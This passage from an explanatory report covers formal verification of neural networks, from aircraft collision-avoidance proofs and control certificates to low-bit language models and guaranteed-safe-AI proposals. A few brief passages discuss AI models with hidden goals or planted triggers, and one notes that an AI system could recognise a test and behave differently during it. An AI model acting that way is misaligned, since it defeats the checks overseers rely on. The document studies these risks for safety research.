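### Following the aircraft through time

To prove that aircraft avoid each other, a verifier needs a model of their motion, because each turn changes the network's next inputs. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analyzed the prototype under ideal conditions, where the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed all advice instantly, both speeds stayed constant and the intruder flew straight. They defined a near collision as a horizontal distance below 500 feet with no vertical separation.

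Bak and Tran made the problem finite by rounding positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the network. A program can then run the network on each rounded state, however large the network is. They started from all possible near collisions and worked backwards one second at a time, keeping only the earlier states in which the network would give the advice that leads to the near collision. If a path reached back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, the system could fail.

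The search usually found such a path in less than a minute, and replaying the cases without rounding produced the same near collisions. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turned it back. Katz and colleagues had proved properties 3 and 4 for these same networks.

Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. Just outside that range, at 964 feet per second, they found another near collision. Random testing would probably have missed it, because simulations of encounters with shrinking vertical separation averaged 0.07 near collisions per batch of 1.5 million.

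This experiment rounded the inputs to discrete values and left the weights at full precision. The proof applies to the aircraft only if the aircraft rounds its inputs in the same way. The method works only with few inputs, because each additional input multiplies the number of rounded states.

### Certificates for control systems

A safety certificate avoids following whole paths. Suppose a car is d metres from a wall and moves at v metres per second, where v is a whole number. Each second, it travels v metres and then brakes, which lowers v by 1 until the car stops. Define

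V = v(v + 1)/2 − d

At 4 metres per second, the car needs 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 metres to stop. If the wall is 12 metres away, V is −2 and the car stops in time. If the wall is 8 metres away, the car has not hit anything yet, but V is 2 and it will crash in the third second.

Let f(x) be the state that follows x, and let h(x) be positive when x breaks the safety rule. V is a valid certificate if two statements hold for every state x in a bounded space:

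V(x) ≤ 0 ⇒ h(x) ≤ 0

V(x) ≤ 0 ⇒ V(f(x)) ≤ 0

The upper line means that every state inside the certified region is safe. The lower line means that the next state is also inside the region. A system that starts in the region therefore stays safe forever, although the proof considers only a single step. In the car example, h is −d, and V does not change from one second to the next.

V has no known formula for most systems, so *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) trained a network to compute it. A MILP solver then searched for states that violated either condition, and training continued on these counterexamples until none remained. This produced verified certificates for nine control tasks with two to six state variables, including balancing a pole and steering a robot dog around an obstacle.

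If V is positive everywhere, the certified region is empty and both conditions hold trivially. Yang, Hu and colleagues saw the region shrink to nothing in some experiments. To counteract this, they added a term to the training error that expands the region to include safe states from which the system enters it in one step.

The model of the environment is the weaker part of the proof. In seven of the nine tasks, a trained network replaces the true equations of motion, the true safety limit or both. For the robot dog, that network learned the robot's motion from recorded data. The proof applies to these approximations, and a real robot may move differently.

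The 2026 competition included 12 queries from this work. The best tools proved six and refuted six, probably because the benchmark includes each network both before and after training on counterexamples. A related benchmark tested whether a controller brings a drone back to a stable position. α-β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 68 of its 80 properties and refuted 12, and no other tool proved any.

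### Boxes around sentences

All of these properties concern physical quantities or numbers with an agreed meaning. For language, researchers first have to decide how to represent what a sentence means. The safeNLP benchmark, by Marco Casadio, Ekaterina Komendantskaya and two colleagues, is one attempt. It contains two small classifiers, one for users who ask whether they are talking to a robot, which EU law requires chatbots to disclose, and one for medical queries.

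The language model Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for sentences with similar meanings. Here each embedding has 30 numbers, and the classifier that reads them has 128 hidden neurons. Each sentence in the positive class has variants, made by altering its characters and words and by having another language model rephrase it. The property is that the classifier gives the positive answer at every point in the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all of that sentence's variants.

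In the competition, α-β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 queries, proving 418 and refuting 662. How much these results mean for actual sentences depends on how well the boxes match the paraphrases.

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, and three paraphrases of a sentence had the embeddings (0.1, 0.2), (0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.6). The smallest box containing them runs from 0.1 to 0.3 for the first number and from 0.1 to 0.6 for the second. It includes the corner (0.3, 0.6), although perhaps no sentence has that embedding, or only one with a different meaning. A fourth paraphrase at (0.35, 0.3) would lie outside the box. With 30 numbers, a box has about a billion corners, and the paraphrases of one sentence can be near only a few of them.

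The solver's results are exact, but they apply to boxes in the embedding space rather than to sentences. A counterexample may therefore be a point that no sentence produces, and a proof may not cover paraphrases that a user would type. The proof also starts from the embedding, so it does not cover mistakes by Sentence-BERT.

### Candidate properties for a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every possible next token. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Prompts and answers are therefore strings of bits, and rules about them can take the same form as the aircraft rules. But the aircraft rules are about numbers, and there is no agreed way to translate words such as "dangerous" and "honest" into numbers.

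| Property | Can people state it over input and output bits? | Extra formal object needed | Attempts to supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never outputs a listed string | Yes | None | Not needed |
| Refuses dangerous requests | Only with a substitute for "dangerous" | A model of meaning | Embedding boxes, trained classifiers |
| Makes only true statements | Only in narrow fields | A model of the world | Proof checkers, models of physical systems |
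| Never contradicts its own beliefs | No | A map from internal states to beliefs | Probes |
| Has no hidden goals | Only for particular symptoms | Models of internal states and of the world | Searches for triggers |

**A listed string.** The property that a model never outputs a listed string is easy to write and hard to prove directly. The formula needs a copy of the network for each generated token, and with 100,000 possible tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens. The property is also usually false for an unprotected model, because programs often pick the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, and in exact arithmetic the softmax gives every token a probability above zero. The simple solution is a filter that removes any token that would complete the string. A proof about the filter does not involve the model's weights. But the guarantee covers only the exact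 string, so a model that must not reveal a password could still spell it backwards.

**Dangerous requests.** The property would be "if x is a dangerous request, f(x) is a refusal". A list of requests misses new wordings, and the danger may depend on the user's purpose or on a series of questions that each look harmless. One workaround is to let a trained classifier D decide what is dangerous and another, R, decide what counts as a refusal:

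D(x) = 1 ⇒ R(f(x)) = 1

This is again a statement about bits. The 2026 benchmark that pairs an image generator with a second network is similar. The generator should draw a car at a requested distance, and the second network estimates the drawn car's distance because nobody has a formula for it. Each proof shows that the two networks agree, but both could be wrong. For a language model, a proof would not cover any dangerous request that D misses, and the solver could refute the property with a meaningless string that D labels as dangerous.

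**Honesty.** If honesty means making only true statements, specifying it requires a formal account of the facts. Some fields, such as mathematics, have one. For example, "every theorem in the output comes with a proof that Lean accepts" is a precise property that a filter can enforce. Most medical or political claims can't be checked this way.

Honesty can also mean that a model's answers match its beliefs, even if those are mistaken. The solver's formula for a network already has variables for the neurons, so it can refer to internal states, but it lacks a definition of which states amount to a belief. Researchers train probes, small classifiers meant to extract such information from a model's neurons, but a probe can be wrong in the same way as D. The 2026 certificates for GPT-2's attention heads concern internal behaviour but are far from an account of beliefs.

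**Hidden goals.** Some symptoms of a hidden goal can be written as a formula. One example is a short phrase that makes a language model produce an output from a given list on most of a set of prompts, which is the text counterpart of the universal perturbations of Narodytska and colleagues. A proof that no such phrase exists would rule out one type of planted trigger, but a model could still have a hidden goal that doesn't depend on a phrase.

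A general definition could refer to behaviour or to internal states. A behavioural definition needs a list of harmful outcomes and a model of the world that determines which outputs cause them. An internal definition needs an account of what a goal is inside a network. Two networks can give the same output on every input but compute it differently. Under an internal definition, only one of them might have a hidden goal, and no property of inputs and outputs could distinguish them.

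### The value of a partial specification

Katz and colleagues specified Property 7 of the aircraft networks in a few lines in 2017, but their solver ran out of time trying to prove it. Nine years later, better tools settled it within two minutes. Nobody yet has a formula for honesty or the absence of hidden goals that a solver could check, and neither faster solvers nor binarizing the network would help to write one.

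One argument for partial specifications is that they have exposed errors, such as the disagreement between network and table in property 8. The competition included networks from Collins Aerospace that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts. The company describes checks of correctness and robustness as crucial for approval by aviation authorities. Casadio and colleagues suggest that verified classifiers could screen the inputs of larger language systems. Such a filter can be useful even if nobody can specify the larger system.

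The opposing view is that people prove the properties they can write down, while the main risks fall outside those properties. The ACAS Xu prototype supports this view. Dozens of its networks provably followed the rules for an intruder straight ahead, yet the system could still steer an aircraft into a near collision. An attacker who looks for a way around a specification makes the problem worse, because a proof about listed strings or known triggers doesn't protect against unlisted methods.

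The value of a partial specification therefore depends on how closely it matches the harm people want to prevent. Bak and Tran could match it closely for the aircraft, because a few equations describe the motion and the harm is defined as coming within 500 feet of another aircraft. For a general language model, the properties that people can state today mostly concern particular strings, small numerical changes and the outputs of other networks. Programmes for guaranteed safe AI aim to supply the missing models of the world. Their proofs would depend on the accuracy of those models, as the robot dog's certificate depends on the accuracy of its own.

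## Low-bit language models and the size of their formulas

Researchers and companies already build language models with weights almost as discrete as those of the small classifiers in the solver experiments. This saves memory and energy, but most of the computation around those weights still uses 8- or 16-bit numbers.

### Ternary weights

Microsoft's BitNet b1.58 line began with *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024). In these models, every weight in the linear layers, which compute weighted sums, is −1, 0 or +1. The name comes from the log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits needed to encode a choice among three values. To obtain these values, a program divides a layer's weights by their average absolute value and rounds each result to the nearest of −1, 0 and +1. For example, the weights 0.02, −0.5, 0.3 and −0.06 have an average absolute value of 0.22. Dividing them by 0.22 gives about 0.09, −2.27, 1.36 and −0.27,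 which round to 0, −1, +1 and 0. The layer keeps 0.22 to scale its outputs.

Small models lose a lot of accuracy when their weights are binary or ternary. *Spectra* (2024) compared language models with 99 million parameters on predicting the last word of a passage. The full-precision model was right 26.5% of the time, the ternary one 20.0% and the binary one 14.0%.

*BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger ternary model, with 2 billion parameters, trained on 4 trillion tokens. It averaged 54.2 over 16 tests. Among five full-precision models of similar size, Qwen2.5 1.5B had the highest average, 55.2, and the other four ranged from 42.1 to 48.7. BitNet was slightly better than Qwen at grade-school math (58.4 to 56.8) but worse at harder math problems (43.4 to 53.0). The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ternary weights, because Qwen had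 fewer parameters and more than four times as much training data.

Most of the larger ternary models were converted from trained full-precision models. In *CAT-Q*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) converted ten models, the largest with 235 billion parameters. On five tests of common-sense reasoning, the largest model's average score fell from 79.6% to 69.1%. A full-precision model from the same family with 8 billion parameters scored 71.6% and needed less memory. Llama2-70B's average fell less, from 76.5% to 72.7%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the 235-billion-parameter model lost more accuracy because it uses only some of its weights for each token.

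*BitShare* (2026) compressed models further to find where they break down. It measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. For Llama-2, perplexity doubled at 2.02 bits per weight in the 7-billion-parameter model and at 1.61 bits in the 70-billion-parameter model, so the larger model tolerated more compression. The reverse was true for Llama-3, where perplexity doubled at 2.30 bits in the 8-billion-parameter model and at 2.91 bits in the 70-billion-parameter model.

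The strongest ternary models of late 2026 appear to be the 27-billion-parameter Bonsai models from PrismML, which grew out of a Caltech research group. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) introduced ternary and binary versions of the open model Qwen3.6 27B. According to PrismML's *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf*, the original averaged 85.1 over 15 tests, the ternary version 80.5 and the binary version 76.1.

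Two months later, PrismML's *Introducing Bonsai 2 27B* reported an average of 83.9 for a new ternary model, compared with 85.4 for its full-precision original, and called the compression practically "lossless". Figures in PrismML's *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B* show large losses on long tasks that the averages did not reflect.

| Test | Full precision | Bonsai 2, September 2026 | Bonsai 2.5, November 2026 |
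|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 80.6 | 60.8 | 75.6 |
| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 30.1 | 0 | 27 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 70.8 | 52.8 | 60.1 |
| Using apps (AppWorld) | 93.2 | 51.2 | 90.5 |
| Short programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 87.6 | 83.8 | 83.0 |

PrismML explains that small errors can compound from one step of a task to the next. Bonsai 2.5 recovered most of the loss, although it is still almost 11 points behind on command-line tasks. A model of this size can therefore perform well with ternary weights, but how much performance it loses depends heavily on the task.

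### One transformer block

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of similar blocks. In Ma and colleagues' model, each linear layer first rounds its inputs to 8-bit integers. It scales a token's numbers so that the largest has an absolute value of 127. The numbers 0.5, −2 and 1.2 become 32, −127 and 76. A neuron with weights +1, 0 and −1 then computes

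32 − 76 = −44

using only whole numbers. To return to the original scale, the program multiplies −44 by 2/127 and by the layer's weight scale. With a weight scale of 0.22, the result is about −0.152, while the unrounded inputs would have given −0.154.

Although the weighted sum is discrete, the rescaling is not, and its factor, here 2/127, changes with the input. In a binarized classifier, the rescaling constants are fixed and can be folded into a whole-number threshold. A BitNet neuron outputs a number instead of a bit, so it has no threshold to fold the rescaling into.

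The other steps are harder to write as logical formulas. Normalization divides each token's numbers by a measure of their size that involves a square root. Attention multiplies computed numbers by one another, and its softmax requires exponentials and a division. Shortcuts add a block's inputs to its outputs without rounding them to a few bits.

| Part | What happens in BitNet | Encoding that fits |
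|---|---|---|
| Input | One of 128,256 tokens | SAT, with 17 bits per token |
| Embedding | A table gives each token a list of numbers | A lookup table with multi-bit entries |
| Normalization | Square root and division | None of those for discrete networks |
| Linear layers | Whole-number sums of 8-bit inputs | Bit-vector SMT |
| Rescaling | Multiplication by factors that depend on the input | None, unless designers fix the factors |
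| Attention | Products of computed numbers, then softmax | None for the softmax |
| Activation function | ReLU, then squaring | Bit-vector SMT, if the numbers are integers |

The SAT encodings for binarized neurons need one-bit inputs and outputs, so they cover none of the layers in this block as it stands. The linear layers come closest to meeting this requirement, and bit-vector SMT can describe their sums exactly. A formula for the whole model exists in principle, since a computer carries out every step on bits, but it would have to reproduce the floating-point arithmetic of the remaining steps, including the order of the additions.

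Bonsai uses ternary weights in more places, including the embedding table and the output layer. But PrismML stores a 16-bit scale for every group of 128 weights and keeps the normalization parameters in higher precision. A neuron with 1,280 inputs therefore adds up ten group sums, each multiplied by its own real-valued scale, so the total is no longer a count. The binary version has the same scales, so it is not a binarized network in the sense used for the digit classifiers, even though its weights are one bit each.

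### Binary activations

To use the SAT encodings directly, designers would have to reduce the activations to one bit as well. This is much harder for transformers than for image classifiers. *BiBench* (2023) found that advanced methods preserved 78% to 86% of full-precision accuracy in convolutional networks, while no method exceeded 70% overall in transformers. The paper attributes the difference to attention, which multiplies activations by other activations. Training can adjust a binary weight to make up for lost information, but it can't directly adjust a binary activation.

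*Binarized Neural Machine Translation* (2023) binarized one part of a translation model at a time to find which part reduced quality most. One-bit weights left the training loss almost unchanged, as did one-bit activations in the feed-forward layers. Binarizing the inputs to the attention layers caused by far the largest drop in quality. A model with both one-bit weights and binary attention products scored only 9.4 BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how closely a translation matches human ones.

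Better training has narrowed the gap. The next table gives BLEU scores from *Robust Training of Neural Networks at Arbitrary Precision and Sparsity* (2024), which reduced the precision of the linear layers.

| Bits per weight | Bits per activation | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32 | 33.9 | 29.8 |
| 1 | 4 | 33.7 | 28.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 32.5 | 27.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 28.3 | 23.6 |

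With 4-bit activations, one-bit weights cost at most 1.5 points. Moving from two bits to one bit per activation cost about 4 more.

Fully binary transformers exist mainly for classifying text. *BiT* (Liu, Oğuz and colleagues, 2022) binarized the weights and activations of BERT, and its best model came within 5.9% of the full-precision model on GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tasks. The method also learns real-valued scaling factors. *COBRA* (2025), a chip design for binary transformers, replaces the softmax with a function suited to binary hardware, which would also remove an obstacle for solvers.

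Generating text is harder than classifying it, because the model has to choose among many words at every step. According to *Binary and Ternary Natural Language Generation* (2023), simply binarizing a text-generating transformer can make training fail altogether. *BWTA* (2026) compromises by using binary weights and ternary activations, in both BERT and large language models. Two bits can represent each ternary activation, so the sums in the linear layers are still counts of literals, apart from any scaling factors. BWTA therefore suits the SAT encodings better than BitNet does, although it was designed for speed. Its matrix multiplication runs 16 to 24 times faster than the 16-bit version.

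The closest thing to a language model made of logic gates is probably the network in *Recurrent Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, which translates English to German. It processes a sentence step by step, carrying a state forward instead of using attention. No one seems to have built a general-purpose chatbot from logic gates.

### A formula for 100 tokens

How large would the formula for a ternary language model be? The following figures are a rough calculation, not a published result. They rest on four assumptions:

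- The linear layers contain 2 billion weights, and the model applies each weight once per token.
- The prompt has 100 tokens, and the property concerns only the next token.
- The solver handles neurons whole, so each weight adds one literal per token.
- Every activation is a single bit. This is false for BitNet and makes the estimate too low.

The formula then contains

2 × 10⁹ × 100 = 2 × 10¹¹

literal occurrences. Weights of zero contribute nothing. Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey (2026), in *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs*, counted zeros in 29 ternary models and found 42% in BitNet 2B4T, which reduces the total to about 1.2 × 10¹¹. *TOM* (2026) gives a much higher share for BitNet models, over 70% in most layers, but even that would only halve the remaining total. At four bytes per literal, 1.2 × 10¹¹ literals take up nearly 500 gigabytes.

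Jia and Rinard compared solvers on a digit classifier with 18,000 non-zero weights, each used once per image. The language model's formula would be more than six million times larger than the classifier's.

Dropping the third or fourth assumption makes the formula larger still. Even Sinz's compact parallel counter needs up to seven clauses per literal, or roughly 10¹² in total. With 8-bit activations, each of the 1.2 × 10¹¹ additions takes at least eight one-bit adders. Each adder needs 14 clauses, eight for the sum and six for the carry, for a total of about 1.3 × 10¹³. By comparison, the digit formulas of 2017 averaged 5 million clauses.

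Attention also requires multiplications that a solver cannot reduce to additions. Suppose the model has 30 layers, each 2,500 numbers wide, and each token attends to itself and all earlier tokens, so that 100 tokens form 5,050 pairs. Each pair needs about 5,000 multiplications per layer, half for the scores and half for the weighted average, or about 760 million across all pairs and layers. If the factors had 8 bits, each multiplication would start with 64 AND gates, and each gate would take three clauses. The total would be about 1.5 × 10¹¹ clauses before any additions. This estimate leaves out the softmax and normalization.

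The formula is large partly because it repeats the same weights 100 times with different variables. A specialized solver could store them once. A token's values in these models depend only on that token and earlier ones, so if a property fixes the first 90 tokens, the solver can compute their values in advance. It then needs a formula only for the last ten, which cuts the number of literals by a factor of ten.

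The number of possible prompts is

128,256¹⁰⁰ ≈ 6 × 10⁵¹⁰

There are too many possible prompts to try them all, but their number is less of an obstacle for a solver. A 100-token prompt has 1,700 bits at 17 bits per token, about twice as many as a black-and-white digit image with 784 pixels. The main difference from the digit networks is the amount of computation between input and output.

The size of the formula also does not determine the solving time, as Jia and Rinard's tests showed. Some properties of very large networks are easy to check. For example, if only one token of the prompt may change, 128,256 runs of the model are enough, and no formula is needed. PrismML measured about 3,200 prompt tokens per second for Bonsai 2.5 on one data-centre processor. At that speed, the runs would take a little over an hour, or about 16 years if two tokens may change. The estimate of the formula's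 size does show that current solvers would have difficulty even loading it, but how long a search would then take is unknown.

### Memory and energy

When a model generates text for a single user, the processor spends most of its time fetching weights from memory, so the time per token depends mainly on the bits per weight. A 27-billion-parameter model takes up about 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Bonsai's ternary weights would fit in 5.9 gigabytes and its binary weights in 3.9, which is small enough for a recent iPhone.

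Ternary weights also save energy, because they replace multiplications with additions and subtractions. Ma and colleagues use 0.007 picojoules as the energy for adding two 8-bit integers and 0.34 picojoules for multiplying two 16-bit floating-point numbers. They estimate that BitNet's matrix arithmetic takes 0.028 joules, compared with 0.347 joules for Qwen2.5 1.5B.

Neither saving requires the sparse neurons and low thresholds that made small networks easy to verify. BitNet rounds a weight to zero if its absolute value is less than half the average. Shrinking every weight by the same factor also shrinks this cut-off, so it creates no new zeros, whereas it would with the fixed cut-off that Narodytska and colleagues used in 2020. If weights follow a bell curve, BitNet's rule sets about 31% of them to zero. Georganas and colleagues found that between 30% and 51% of weights were zero across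 the 29 models, compared with 97% in Jia and Rinard's digit classifier.

The usual storage format packs five ternary weights into one byte, however many of them are zero. Georganas and colleagues propose a format that takes less space when more weights are zero. It uses one bit per weight to record whether the weight is zero, and a second bit for the sign if it is not. The average is 2 − z bits per weight, where z is the share of zeros. For BitNet, this gives 1.58 bits instead of 1.625, a saving of about 3%. Raising the share of zeros to 97% would reduce the average to 1.03 bits. That would save about a third of the memory but remove nearly 95% of the model's nonzero weights, and the saving is unlikely to be worth the loss of accuracy.

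Low thresholds do not save memory, because memory use depends on the number of weights, not on the size of their sums. Ma and colleagues chose squared ReLU partly because it can make a model sparser, since it outputs zero for every negative sum. But different neurons output zero on different inputs, so a formula that covers all inputs has to include every neuron except those that a solver first proves have a constant output.

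## Whether more discretization would make advanced systems verifiable

The case for making advanced AI systems more discrete, so that solvers can prove them safe, depends on four premises:

1. **Construction.** Developers can build a capable system in discrete form, or train a discrete system to copy a capable one.
2. **Decision.** Solvers can decide formulas of that system's size and structure.
3. **Specification.** People can write the safety property as a formula.
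4. **Transfer.** A proof about the network also holds for the deployed system and its surroundings.

All of them must hold for the same system and the same property. It doesn't help if one network is capable and a different one is easy to verify.

Specification matters most. Engineers can sometimes do without a discrete network, or without any proof about the large network, but they always need to state what they want to prove, and discretization does almost nothing to help with that.

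### Construction and decision

Every deployed network runs on chips that handle only bits, so it is already a Boolean circuit that a solver could in principle take as input. The difficulty is the circuit's size. Discretization makes the circuit smaller and more regular, but it doesn't make an unprovable network provable in principle.

A system discretized in the stronger sense would consist entirely of one-bit neurons or logic gates. Nobody seems to have built a general-purpose language model this way, and one-bit activations still make transformers much less accurate. That loss of accuracy keeps shrinking, which is a fair reason for optimism.

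That progress doesn't by itself produce the sparse neurons and low thresholds that made small networks easy to verify. If developers copied a capable model into a discrete one, a proof about the copy wouldn't cover the original, so they would have to deploy the copy and accept whatever ability it had lost.

The evidence on whether solvers can decide such formulas is also discouraging at present. Current solvers would struggle even to load the formula for a ternary language model, and they have timed out on logic-gate networks as small as those of Kresse and colleagues. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects more general doubts, including the view that nobody can prove any interesting property of an extremely complex system. The best counterexample is seL4, an operating-system kernel with formal proofs of its properties. But its developers put great effort into designing the code and the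 proofs together, while training produces weights that nobody designed for a proof.

Discretization isn't clearly the best way to make it easier to decide whether a network has a given property. Full-precision networks now have higher certified accuracy than binarized ones, though differences in training may explain part of the gap.

### Two proposals for guaranteed safety

The best-known proposals for provably safe AI do not depend on binarized networks. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects its environment, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Clark Barrett, who helped create Reluplex, is one of the paper's 17 authors.

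A water tank makes a simple example. The tank holds 100 litres, and each minute a controller reads the level h and adds u litres, where u is between 0 and 10. The tank also loses d litres per minute through a drain. The world model is

next level = h + u − d, with d between 0 and 3

and the specification is that the level never exceeds 100. Suppose a verifier can show that the controller always chooses u = 0 when h is above 90. If h is 90 or less, the next level is at most 100. If h is higher, the level cannot rise. A tank that starts at or below 100 litres therefore never overflows.

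The world model here is deliberately crude and gives only a range for the drain. Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model to cover every relevant effect, if possible by including more behaviours than can really occur. The proof then holds despite errors in the model, as long as the real drain stays within the range.

Dalrymple and colleagues also accept guarantees weaker than a proof, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. Testing alone can provide such a limit only under strong assumptions. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but that rate could rise if other drivers start to behave more aggressively around such cars. An AI system could also recognize a test and behave differently during it. For comparison, they cite bridges built in the 1870s, about a quarter of which collapsed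 within a decade. Better theory later helped to bring the rate below 0.4% per decade.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, call provable safety the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They want powerful hardware to run only proof-carrying code, which comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. They expect that such programs "will generally not be neural networks", because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover the algorithms, and AI would then rewrite them as ordinary code.

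One of their arguments is too strong, because the lack of a known proof is weak evidence that a system is unsafe. They argue that a computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, some sequence of states must violate it, and a powerful adversary may find that sequence. This is correct for a precisely defined computer, but a true property may have only proofs that are too long for anyone to write down. An adversary also faces a hard search for a violation.

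### Proofs about the physical world

The strongest objections concern whether proofs carry over to the physical world. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that no engineered physical system comes with a proof of good behaviour. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but it covered only bugs in the program, not the landing itself or a faulty transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

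Dickson also considers what it would take to prove that a DNA sequence is harmless. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Simulating a human body would also require starting data. Mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which Google researchers did in 2024, produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take more than a million petabytes.

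In a reply published with the essay, a reader objects that the actual proposals include much narrower guarantees, such as DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This is a good answer to the demand for a simulated body, because a synthesizer can compare each order with a list, and engineers can prove that the comparison works. But like a filter for forbidden strings, this guarantee doesn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list.

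Over-approximation is a second answer. In the tank example, nobody has to simulate the water molecules if a range for the drain rate is enough. The method becomes less useful as the range grows. If the model of a conversation allows a listener to do anything after reading an answer, giving no answer may be the only provably harmless option. Dickson's example of misinformation is hard for this reason, because it lacks a world model. It also lacks a specification of misinformation, since even a genuine photograph can mislead when someone shows it out of context.

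Dickson describes the advocates as wanting guaranteed failure rates of zero. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition is broader, since it also allows limits on the probability of failure. Such a limit is only as reliable as the model behind it. *On Controllability of AI* quotes an extreme version of this worry from AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who notes that a revision of physics could make a proof irrelevant. In most engineering, an incorrect friction range or a broken sensor is a more likely problem.

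Hatfield-Dodds (2024) takes a milder position in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supporting formal verification as part of a portfolio of methods but saying that many papers "substantially over-claim". This criticism seems right for arguments about whole AI systems, but it would be too harsh for verification against narrow specifications, which has found real errors in neural networks for aircraft.

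Discretization helps with one part of transfer, because whole-number arithmetic removes the rounding differences between the formula and the program. It does not affect whether the drain really loses between 0 and 3 litres.

### Small verified parts beside a large model

Engineers can often avoid proving anything about the large network by dividing the system into parts. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) gives the simplest rule for this, called assume-guarantee reasoning. Engineers prove that a system has property P by showing that one component ensures P under an assumption A, and that the other component makes A true. In the tank example, A is "the controller adds at most 10 litres, and none when the level is above 90". The proof about the water uses only A, so it doesn't depend on how the controller works inside.

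*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) applies this division to physical systems with a neural component. Users write the network's part of the specification once, in a language called Vehicle. Its compiler can turn it into a training error, a query for the verifier Marabou, and code for a proof assistant, where people prove the rest of the system safe. This prevents the verifier from proving one condition while the proof about the rest of the system relies on another. People still have to find a condition that is strong enough for the safety proof and true of the network.

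Suppose a large AI model now controls the tank, but a short guard program between the model and the valve limits u to 10 and sets it to 0 whenever the level is above 90. The earlier proof then holds whatever the model outputs, even if an attacker has replaced its weights. The solver needs no formula for the model, so the model's size and precision don't matter. Tegmark and Omohundro propose a general version of this approach, in which an untrusted AI must supply a safety proof with each action it recommends, and secure hardware checks the proof before allowing the action.

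Guards work well when a few measurable quantities determine what is safe. If the danger depends on an image or a sentence, the guard may itself need a trained network. Ladner and colleagues report that the networks in their benchmarks for such components are tiny. The sentence filters have about 4,000 parameters, the control certificates between 1,000 and 4,000, and the drone controller 275.

This is probably the best use for binarized and logic-gate networks in advanced systems. A small component may lose little accuracy when it is made discrete, a proof about it can apply exactly to the running program, and a separately verified checker can confirm the certificate. Faster verification is a lesser advantage, because general-purpose verifiers already handle full-precision networks of this size. The limitation is again specification, because a language model's most dangerous output may be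 a plan that the filter classifies as harmless.

### Splitting a large network

Assume-guarantee reasoning can also divide a single network. In *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025) built CoVeNN, a tool that cuts a network into consecutive pieces and verifies them one at a time with an existing verifier. For each cut, it needs a range for every value passed from one piece to the next.

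In the paper's example, two neurons link the halves of a small network, and the property to verify is that the first output is always larger than the second. CoVeNN searches for suitable ranges in four steps.

1. Fast bound propagation shows that the neurons stay within −5 to 5 and −10 to 10. These ranges are correct but too wide to prove the property for the second half.
2. Sampled inputs give values only from −2 to 2 and from −4 to 4. These ranges may be too narrow, because sampling can miss extremes.
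3. CoVeNN tries ranges in between, −3 to 3 and −5 to 5. The verifier cannot prove that the first half stays inside them.
4. The failed attempt still yields proven limits of −4 to 4 and −7 to 7. Starting from these, the verifier proves the property for the second half.

The experiments used autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input, and residual networks for CIFAR-10 images. They checked 20 robustness properties per network and limited each query to an hour and 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. The last three columns give the number of properties proved.

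| Network | Layers | Parameters | CoVeNN with NeuralSAT | NeuralSAT alone | α-β-CROWN alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, basic | 20 | 10,000 | 20 | 3 | 1 |
| Autoencoder, wide | 20 | 39,000 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Autoencoder, deep | 28 | 15,000 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual, 6 blocks | 20 | 113,000 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Residual, 12 blocks | 38 | 230,000 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual, 18 blocks | 56 | 348,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
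| Residual, 36 blocks | 110 | 706,000 | 13 | 0 | 0 |

CoVeNN proved 95 of the 140 properties, nearly seven times as many as the better of the two verifiers alone. Most of the gain came from using less memory. CoVeNN had no advantage on the smallest residual network, which it did not cut. Improving the ranges also helped, since a version that skipped this step proved only 45 properties. But on the largest network, which was cut into only three pieces, that version did just as well, proving 13 properties.

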